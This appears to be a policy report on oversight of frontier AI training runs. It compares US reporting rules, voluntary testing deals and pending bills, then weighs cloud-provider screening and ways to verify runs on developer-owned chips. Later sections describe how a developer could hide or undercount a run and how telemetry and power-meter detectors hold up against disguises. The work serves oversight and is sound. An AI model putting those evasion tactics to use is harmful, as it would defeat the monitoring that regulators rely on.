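For 15 months the United States had its own system of advance reports. Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The reports were to cover the training, how the model was protected against theft, who held its parameters,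 and the results of tests in which experts tried to make it misbehave.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above 10^20 operations per second to report it, so xAI had the same duty at Colossus 1 as a cloud company would have had.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made both kinds of report quarterly and extended them to activities planned for the next six months. The government would then have had a record of the example run before it started. Officials could also have compared the two kinds of report. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If its owner reported only the example run, about three-quarters of those operations would be unexplained. Most of them might be for inference or small experiments, but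 officials would have known how much computation to ask about.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, and Commerce never completed the regulation. xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025 but probably did much of the training while the duty still applied.

The revocation ended the federal government's right to advance notice of domestic training runs and to reports on large clusters. American states later borrowed the order's threshold for models, as CSIS notes, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers. Neither these laws nor the AI Act replaces the cluster reports, which were the part of the order that applied most directly to self-supply.

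### What the federal government asks for now

The federal government now relies mainly on voluntary agreements. Its interest in testing models grew after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws. White House officials briefly considered requiring review before release, but Trump's June executive order instead set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

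CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the testing. By June it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Under these agreements, officials can examine what a model can do before its public release, but they don't receive a report when training starts. By the time a model is ready for testing, it has usually finished its most expensive stage.

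Outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. The government finished the framework's details in August but hadn't released them when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

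A second set of promises, covering the companies' internal arrangements, comes from an accord the White House reached in September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for carrying it out. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, negotiated the dates.

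Companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but no date is set for the auditor to finish any work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges also remain voluntary. An auditor with access to Google's compute records could still learn more about a training run than any American official currently does, but this depends on what each company hires its auditor to examine.

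Microsoft didn't sign the accord, but it has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. Meta signed the accord, although it wasn't on the June list of testing agreements. Amazon appears on neither list, so it seems to have promised the federal government the least of the five companies that train large models on their own computers.

The government has some binding power over finished models. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. The order depended on what the models could do and who was using them, so it would have applied equally if Anthropic had owned every chip. But officials could issue it only because they already knew the models existed.

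### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

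**The FRONTIER Act** has the longest history of the three bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, they and other members proposed the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

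The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill regulating AI developers, defines 22 terms, none of which is a compute provider, data centre or cluster. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no duties for compute providers or for operators of data centres or clusters. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, so it would treat Google and Anthropic alike, whoever supplies their compute.

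Its heavier duties depend on money as well as compute. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Spending includes both rent and equipment purchases, to the extent that they are attributable to AI development. At SpaceX's rate, a company that rented the example cluster would pass $1 billion with that run alone, while Google can buy enough Ironwoods for the run for about $520 million. Google spends too much on AI overall to benefit from this difference, but another owner could stay below a dollar threshold that a renter would cross by doing the same work.

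The definitions also appear to contain a drafting error. The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls or is controlled by another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that a parent owns directly. Congress would presumably fix this, since otherwise a company might avoid the thresholds by putting its AI laboratory directly under the parent.

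Very large developers would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* (IVO) to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the government within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Google's scheduler logs counted as relevant records, an outsider could see them without any cloud company being involved.

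The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last 45 days, half the length of the example run, and a final order would last 90. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. At SpaceX's rate, 100,000 GPUs cost nearly $28 million a day to rent, so a company might not leave them idle just to avoid the fine, although deliberate violations would also be crimes. The larger obstacle is the written finding of imminent catastrophic risk that the secretary would need for a final order, which would be hard to make about a model still in training that nobody outside the company has tested.

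**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime, but the licence they describe is for release. A company could apparently train a model on its own chips and let its own staff use it without permission.

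The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

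One of the regulator's powers could apply to training directly. The regulator could require a company to respect limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most obvious of which is compute. The federal government could use this power to cap the size of a training run on a company's own computers, but it would need a reliable way to measure the run. Evaluators already working in the building would be better placed to do that than officials who receive quarterly reports.

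Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency powers would start much sooner. A single cluster could complete the example run six times in those 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on compute providers or data centres in any of the three current bills. Their comparison is short and could have left out a minor duty. But each bill mainly aims to oversee developers and the people who check them, which suggests that Congress has moved away from using cloud companies as intermediaries for domestic AI safety.

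### The example run at Google

Suppose Google does the example run on its own TPUs after all three state laws take effect. It plans to offer the model in Europe, and its staff use the model for two months before release. The table shows what each government would learn.

| Moment | European Commission | American states | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Nothing yet, though Google has to estimate the compute | General safety framework, already public | Nothing |
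| By about day 14 | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
| Day 29, when the run passes 10^26 | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing |
| Day 90, when training ends | Compute and training time, if it asks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Two months of internal use | More information, if it asks | Possibly a summary of internal-use risks in California | Test results, if Google offers early access |
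| Release | Model report under the code | Transparency report | Nothing further required |

The entries would be the same if Anthropic did the run on rented chips, except that the cloud company would also have its own records. They would be nearly the same if Microsoft or Amazon did the run. Amazon and Meta would each probably provide less at one stage, because Amazon doesn't appear to have a federal testing agreement and Meta hasn't signed the European code.

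American officials could therefore first hear of the run from the European Commission, if it chose to share what might be confidential business information. They could also learn of it from the news, since Google publicly discussed its Gemini 4 run in July 2026 although no American law required it to. But Google chose the timing and wording, and did not disclose the run's size.

### Models that never leave the building

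SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar definition. A model that only Google's engineers use isn't deployed, however powerful it is, and doesn't trigger a transparency report.

California separately requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This goes further than Meta's promise to send such summaries "as appropriate". But a summary covers only what the company assessed, and Google DeepMind's framework requires a review only for high-risk internal uses. A model could also be in use for nearly three months, which is as long as the example run takes, before the first summary was due.

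The European rules are less clear. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that never intended to offer its model in Europe could still argue that it hadn't placed anything on the market and had no reason to notify the Commission.

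Internal use matters more as companies use AI to do AI research, because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. ARI (2026) argued in the coalition's letter that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. Of the three federal bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this concern most directly. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Commerce Department's testing centre track how well AI systems can develop later ones.

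### Thresholds that only the developer can calculate

These laws all also depend on a number that the developer calculates itself. This may not matter for Gemini 4, since Google publishes a framework and hardly anyone doubts that its best models are frontier models. It matters more for companies near a threshold.

Microsoft's training of MAI-1, for example, passed the European threshold on the earlier estimates but reached less than half of the American one. If MAI-1 were the largest model Microsoft had trained, the company wouldn't be a frontier developer under the state laws, despite being one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world. Microsoft may well have passed 10^26 since then, but outsiders can't tell whether it has, or which side of that threshold Amazon's Nova models fall on.

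Both companies publish safety frameworks anyway, and a company that wants to look responsible has little reason to rely on a technicality. But the weakness would matter in a dispute. If Microsoft told California that a model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, the attorney general could demand documents in an investigation, but they would come from Microsoft. If Microsoft had trained the model in the data centre it rents from Nebius, the attorney general could also have asked Nebius how many chips Microsoft used and for how long.

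## Do well-known domestic developers need provider screening at all?

Provider screening requires cloud companies to verify and report on their customers. The US government would learn almost nothing from it about who the leading American AI developers are. Screening could help officials learn more about what those developers are training and help stop a training run, but only when the developer rents its chips. The table separates these purposes, which the debate tends to mix, and includes a start-up unknown to officials for comparison.

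| Purpose of screening | Anthropic, on rented chips | Google, on its own chips | Unknown start-up, on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the developer | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Adds a name |
| Detecting a training run | Adds a second record | Adds nothing | May be the only record |
| Enforcing a rule | Adds a company that can cut off the chips | Adds nothing | Adds a company that can refuse the chips |

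If Anthropic trains in its own data centre on the TPUs it has ordered, it moves into Google's column.

### A short list of familiar names

The case against screening starts with the small number of companies it would affect. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. Heim and colleagues, who favour screening, also expect it to affect only a small number of large corporations.

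The government has already found these companies without help from their cloud providers. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models covered by Biden's executive order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have turned the survey into quarterly reports and given companies 30 days to answer follow-up questions. A company that no longer met the reporting thresholds would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, which would have kept it on the list for almost two years. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which also allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Officials could use those powers to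 question Anthropic directly, just as they could with Google.

Opponents can add that screening was designed for unfamiliar customers. Banks use it to keep out criminals, and the Commerce Department wanted it to stop foreign hackers. Anthropic is already well known, since it signs computing contracts worth billions of dollars and has filed to sell shares to the public.

Supporters reply that today's list will go out of date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers to frontier training and expect more developers to join them. If a newcomer rents its chips, the provider may be the first outsider to know. Renting 100,000 accelerators is hard to keep secret, but smaller runs attract less attention. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, needs only about 3,200 of the chips in the example run. This is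 a good argument for screening unknown customers, but not for checking the identity of a company as well known as Anthropic.

### Will the list stay short?

Two forecasts from 2025 help answer this. Kumar and Manning project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold each year. They assume 40% of it goes to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* instead starts from the cost of the largest training run and estimates how many other models will come close to it. The low and high figures below are the ends of a 90% range for Kumar and Manning, and cautious and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI.

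| Models counted | Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | Epoch AI | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, per year, 2025–2028 | Kumar and Manning | 6 | 14–16 | 35 |
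| Using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, in 2030 | Epoch AI | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly because training runs keep getting larger. The number near the frontier hardly changes in the middle forecasts. A regulator that raised its threshold along with the largest run would therefore oversee about 15 models a year, but it would stop watching models as powerful as those that worry people today.

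Neither forecast gives a number of companies, but a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 allows a rough conversion. It contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, seven of them American. At the same ratio, the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 would come from about 29 developers, 17 of them American. Their low and high figures would mean roughly 10 and 30 American developers. These estimates are probably too high, since established developers keep adding models. The group may well be larger than Ball and Ramakrishnan's five to ten, but it would still be small enough for an agency to know every member by name.

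The forecasts are hard to check. Epoch AI's middle scenario projected about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but in May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than forecast, or they may have published too little for anyone to count them.

### Knowing the company but not the run

The best argument for screening well-known developers is that a company's name doesn't reveal what it is training, and the uncertainty about those counts supports this. Epoch AI rated its compute estimates as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models on its 2025 list, and none of the nine came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but inferred from the model's performance and Google's resources that its training compute was probably above 10^25.

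Epoch AI estimates some of the other totals from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could make a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 1.5 × 10^26. The 2025 list put Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 and GPT-4.5 below it, but the three models in CSIS's count a year later included GPT-4.5 and left out Opus 4. CSIS relied on such public estimates to conclude that California's SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, and not Google or Anthropic, which are also well-known frontier developers.

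Heim and colleagues want to extend provider checks to domestic customers because, they argue, a dangerous model could come from an American company as easily as from a foreign one. Biden's order required American developers to report their largest runs but provided no way to verify the reports. Providers hold records that the government could use to check them. Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers collect information about domestic customers whose use reached frontier scale, so that the government could compare it with the developers' reports. Their proposal is narrower than Commerce's plan to identify every foreign cloud customer, which critics considered ineffective against hackers and bad for privacy.

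Officials have another reason to want a second record, which is that developers may undercount their compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that loose counting rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, such as calculations they had to repeat and branches they abandoned. Suppose a run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer throws away a quarter of the work after a fault. If the rules let it leave out that quarter, it can report 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. A provider's record would show the full amount, and an official could ask about the difference.

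The provider's record also gives only an upper limit on the size of the run, because it covers everything the customer did with the chips, including experiments and work on other models. If a developer uses several clouds, each provider has only part of the record, and somebody would have to add up their reports. A developer could split a run to stay below the threshold with each provider. The example run exceeds the threshold by a factor of about three, so four providers would be enough, and Anthropic already has at least four. Heim and colleagues think the threshold discourages splitting, because the next generation of models will need about ten times as much compute as the last, and a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. But a run can exceed the threshold by much less than a factor of ten.

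Opponents object that a second reporting channel would cost money and expose trade secrets. Cost is a weak objection for runs of this size, since the chips for the example run would cost about $2.5 billion to rent and the provider already counts the hours for billing. Secrecy is a more serious concern when the provider sells a competing model, though it would learn little new from a short report with fixed contents. The government would learn more, but the 2024 reporting rule would have required it to keep companies' answers confidential.

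Opponents can also argue that company staff and third parties could check the developer's report. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, asked Commerce to let both groups submit reports voluntarily. That channel would work at Google, where provider records can't help. If the government has to build such a channel for Google, it could also use it for Anthropic without involving the cloud companies. But whistleblowers come forward unpredictably, whereas a provider has records of every run, so it seems worth keeping both for a developer that rents its computers.

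Egan and Heim hoped that oversight of compute would show whether leading companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them. But oversight of compute could show this only for promises about the size or timing of training, because a record of chip-hours wouldn't show that a company had weakened or skipped a safety test.

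Renting already makes some developers easier to study, even without a screening rule. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom. For OpenAI, which disclosed the power capacity it rented, the ratio is 1.7. Google DeepMind is harder to measure because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. Ownership alone doesn't explain the difference, since SpaceX's AI business trained in its own data centres and its ratio is only 1.3.

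### Who could stop a run?

Unlike an auditor, a provider can switch off the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could pause a run when its total compute exceeded the amount approved for the developer. If Anthropic had approval for 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the provider would pause the example run on day 58. The government would first need a law that set such limits, and no American law does.

The government could also send the order directly to a well-known American developer. Anthropic, for example, has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of American courts, and would probably obey. If it didn't, officials could order its cloud providers to cut it off. They wouldn't need an identity check to know which providers to contact, because Anthropic has announced its main computing contracts, but they would still need the provider's records to know that the run had exceeded its limit.

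The provider's power matters more when a developer ignores the order or can't be found, and both are more likely with a foreign customer or a shell company than with Anthropic. When Google trains on its own chips, there is no separate provider to carry out the order.

### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, which would avoid much of the argument about individual training runs. Under their *entity-based regulation*, a developer's legal duties would depend on what kind of business it was, regardless of how much compute it used for a particular model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

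They make four main arguments:

- **Training compute is an unreliable sign of danger.** In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved when it had more time to work on a question. The much smaller o1-mini probably used far less than 10^26 operations in training, yet outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics.
- **Training compute is hard to define.** A law would have to say whether to count the work of generating artificial training data, and how to treat a model that goes on learning after its release.
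- **Some dangers don't come from any one model.** A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system.
- **Testing for danger directly could backfire.** If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous through a mistake anywhere in the business, whereas a regulator can approve a drug once and expect it to stay the same. The rules for a covered AI company could range from public disclosures to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations. The company might have to report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its models, including unreleased ones, without anyone having to decide what counted as a "new" model.

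This approach would make the provider's record of a run less important, because a company couldn't escape its duties by reporting 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26. It would also cover Microsoft, whose MAI-1 model seems to have used less than 10^26. Microsoft's contract with Nebius for developing its own models is worth at least $17.4 billion, so Microsoft would spend more than $1 billion a year on that contract alone, even if it ran for more than a decade. But a regulator that wanted to know what Microsoft was training would still have to ask Microsoft or someone who could check.

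The first argument is weaker than it looked in 2025. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the era of ever-larger pre-training was ending, which would have made developers harder to track by their compute. Google has since described the pre-training of Gemini 4 as its most ambitious yet. Tracking training compute misses some capable small models but still helps find the largest projects.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one business, and that the split would be obvious in so small an industry. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They concede that they have no very good answer, but argue that frontier companies would still need rules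 of their own.

The second objection already applies to large training runs. At SpaceX's rate, it would cost a newcomer about $800 million to rent 100,000 GPUs for 29 days, long enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in the example. If the newcomer spent little on anything else that year, it would stay below the $1 billion threshold. An owner might stay below it for longer. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion, but a company that bought them two years ago may now be spending little beyond electricity and salaries. A law could prevent this by counting a share of the purchase price each year. Provider screening would catch the newcomer that rents, but not the owner.

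Combining the two kinds of threshold would help with both. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 does something similar by covering every developer above 10^26 operations and adding heavier duties for those with large revenues. According to the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill. The National Law Review notes that the state's technology department must review the definitions every year.

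The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. It would be a government-supervised industry body with legally binding rules for its members. Lawfare's version would include every frontier developer, including Google and Anthropic, regardless of who owns their chips.

### Fairness between owners and renters

A rule that requires checks only on customers would give a developer that owns its chips a commercial advantage over one that rents them, even if their models were equally powerful. Heim and colleagues warn that regulation could keep smaller companies out of the market and increase the power of the hyperscalers, though they expect their own scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply to so few customers.

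A delay could cost a renter much more than the paperwork would. If a provider delayed the example run for a week to investigate, the developer could owe about $190 million in rent for idle chips, unless its contract excused it. Google's own compliance staff could in theory delay Gemini too, but Google could overrule them. A rich developer could avoid the checks by buying its own chips, but a start-up probably couldn't afford to. The rule alone would rarely persuade a company to buy a cluster, but it would burden companies most if they had no choice but to rent.

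There are good reasons to keep Amazon's records of Anthropic's training, but they don't justify asking more of Anthropic than of Google. Defenders of customer-only checks can argue that the checks use evidence that exists, and that it makes little sense to throw it away because Google has no equivalent. Anthropic could also use the records to show that its report was accurate, while Google would have to ask officials to take its word.

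The rules could be made more equal in several ways. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies exempted American customers, which spared Anthropic but also gave up the second record. Heim and colleagues would count a company's internal use as well, which would put Google under the same rule. Because Google would then be checking itself, they also call for more outside scrutiny, possibly including direct inspections by the regulator. Under such a system, every developer could file the same report on its largest runs, and an inspector could check the figures if there was no cloud company to confirm them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 reporting rule contained the reporting part of this system. Developers would have reported their training runs, and owners of large clusters would have reported those clusters whether or not they rented them out.

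## How could an outsider check a training run on computers the developer owns?

An outsider can estimate a data centre's computing power without anyone's permission. Finding out what the chips are doing takes much more help from the developer. Researchers have tried most of the methods for doing this only on a few chips or in simulations.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector has to confirm both that the work a developer declares happened as described and that the developer did no other large-scale work. The paper is about treaties between rival states, where each side must assume that the other may cheat. Even without that rivalry, an inspector at Google would face the same technical difficulty, because the company under inspection owns the machines, the meters and the logs.

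### Counting from above

An outsider can estimate a data centre's power capacity from satellite images without the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and converts the result into megawatts with a statistical model of several hundred commercial products. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

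Permits are the other main source of information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs a permit that states their number and size. Only some local governments publish these permits.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It has made larger mistakes. For example, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

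This is the only method here that outsiders already use on a large scale. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model that the research company SemiAnalysis sells to businesses.

An outsider can estimate the size of a site without knowing who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as the example run needs. It names Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative".

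### What a one-gigawatt site could do

Suppose satellite images and permits show a site with a capacity of one gigawatt. To estimate the number of chips, we need the power each one requires, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* works this out for a 400-megawatt American data centre. After cooling, networking, storage and ordinary processors, 312 megawatts remain for AI servers. That is enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs, or about 155,000 GPUs. The site therefore needs about 2.6 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate one gigawatt would support about 388,000 GPUs.

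Each of these GPUs has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, two and a half times that of the chips in the example run. At 40% utilisation:

388,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.88 × 10^20 FLOP/s

10^26 ÷ (3.88 × 10^20) ≈ 258,000 seconds, or about three days

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's data centres provide a check on this result. They imply about 895,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that ratio the site would need 3.2 days. Training could be twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use.

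| Share of the site | GPUs | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 388,000 | 3 |
| A quarter | 97,000 | 12 |
| A tenth | 39,000 | 30 |
| 3.3% | 12,900 | 90 |

The first row is based on the optimistic assumption that the whole site can work efficiently on one job, which SpaceX couldn't manage at Colossus 1. The last row is more troubling for an inspector, because a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with one chip in thirty while the other 29 were serving users. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate would change the estimated number of GPUs by more than 100,000, about eight times the number that run would need.

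Electricity bills wouldn't help much either. Epoch AI's cost model of a typical one-gigawatt site assumes average use of 71% of capacity, so a change of three percentage points could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation in demand.

The calculation also shows that reports at fixed intervals can come too late. A site of this size could complete 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. If Google estimated a run's size only on the day it started, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP and use the model for eleven days before the European Union's two-week deadline for notice. A regulator that wanted to act during a run would need notice before the run started and a report of the total afterwards. Quarterly reports would still help check that the developer had accounted for all its chip-hours.

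### Asking the people who work there

Employees can explain things that photographs can't show, such as what a run was for and whether managers meant to hide it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the options most ready to use, because they need no new technology and have precedents in other fields. These programmes can work without the developer's cooperation, but they need at least one well-informed employee to report what they know.

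How well this works depends on how many people know about a run and how loyal they are to the company. That group may be small, as xAI's pre-training team was by mid-May 2026, and the technicians who maintain the machines may not know what the chips are doing. An informant can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so an official would need records to confirm the claim.

Regulators could also interview staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. If engineers separately described the same three months, inconsistencies might reveal a run the company had not reported. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of better lie-detection technology, but warn that governments could abuse it.

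Some people inside AI companies speak up. In its September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer but didn't mention a hidden training run.

### Reading the developer's own records

Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider to falsify the basic billing data (hardware type and hours of use). A developer that uses its own computers produces those data itself and could change them.

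An inspector could make a large training run harder to hide by asking for several kinds of record that the company keeps for different reasons. The scheduler's log of jobs should agree with the power readings, the network traffic and the list of machines under repair, so the company would have to alter them all consistently. Records of this kind exist, since Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on logs from their own clusters.

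The inspector would then try to account for all the chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a register of workloads that an operator could use to show that a large enough share of its chips' time did not go into a big training run. At the one-gigawatt site, that share would be about 97%. If more than 3.3% of the chip-hours in a 90-day period were unexplained, they could hide a run of 10^26 FLOP.

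The register is useful only if its entries are accurate, so the inspector needs to test some of them. One way is to repeat part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training in case a fault forces them to restart. An inspector could pick two consecutive copies, load the earlier one on a computer that both sides trust, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later copy. Repeating a thousandth of the example run would take nine days on 1,000 of the same chips. A government could afford that, but the inspector would need a secure cluster and access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

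A match would show that the declared training happened, but it wouldn't rule out other training on other chips. A developer might also prepare code or data to fool the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved problems.

The inspector could rule out some chips more easily if the developer kept its inference machines in small groups with slow connections to the outside. The groups couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train one large model together in the usual way, so the inspector could check the cables instead of the logs. But the developer couldn't move those chips to training when user demand was low.

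### Recognising training from the outside

Heim and colleagues suggest a way for cloud companies to recognise training on rented chips. A company would first record known jobs on each large type of cluster, then ask customers to declare their work, and investigate if a declaration doesn't fit the pattern of the recorded jobs. In 2026 researchers tested whether such methods still work when someone tries to defeat them.

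In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained software to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. They collected the readings once a second. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, tested the software on them and then improved it.

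In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cable. Their method relies on a brief dip in power when the computer updates the model's parameters, which happens in each training step but not during inference.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) moved the meter further away, to where electricity enters the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

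| Test | Data | Main result | Most difficult disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43% to 87% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% correct on undisguised work | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | At least 87% detected after a day |

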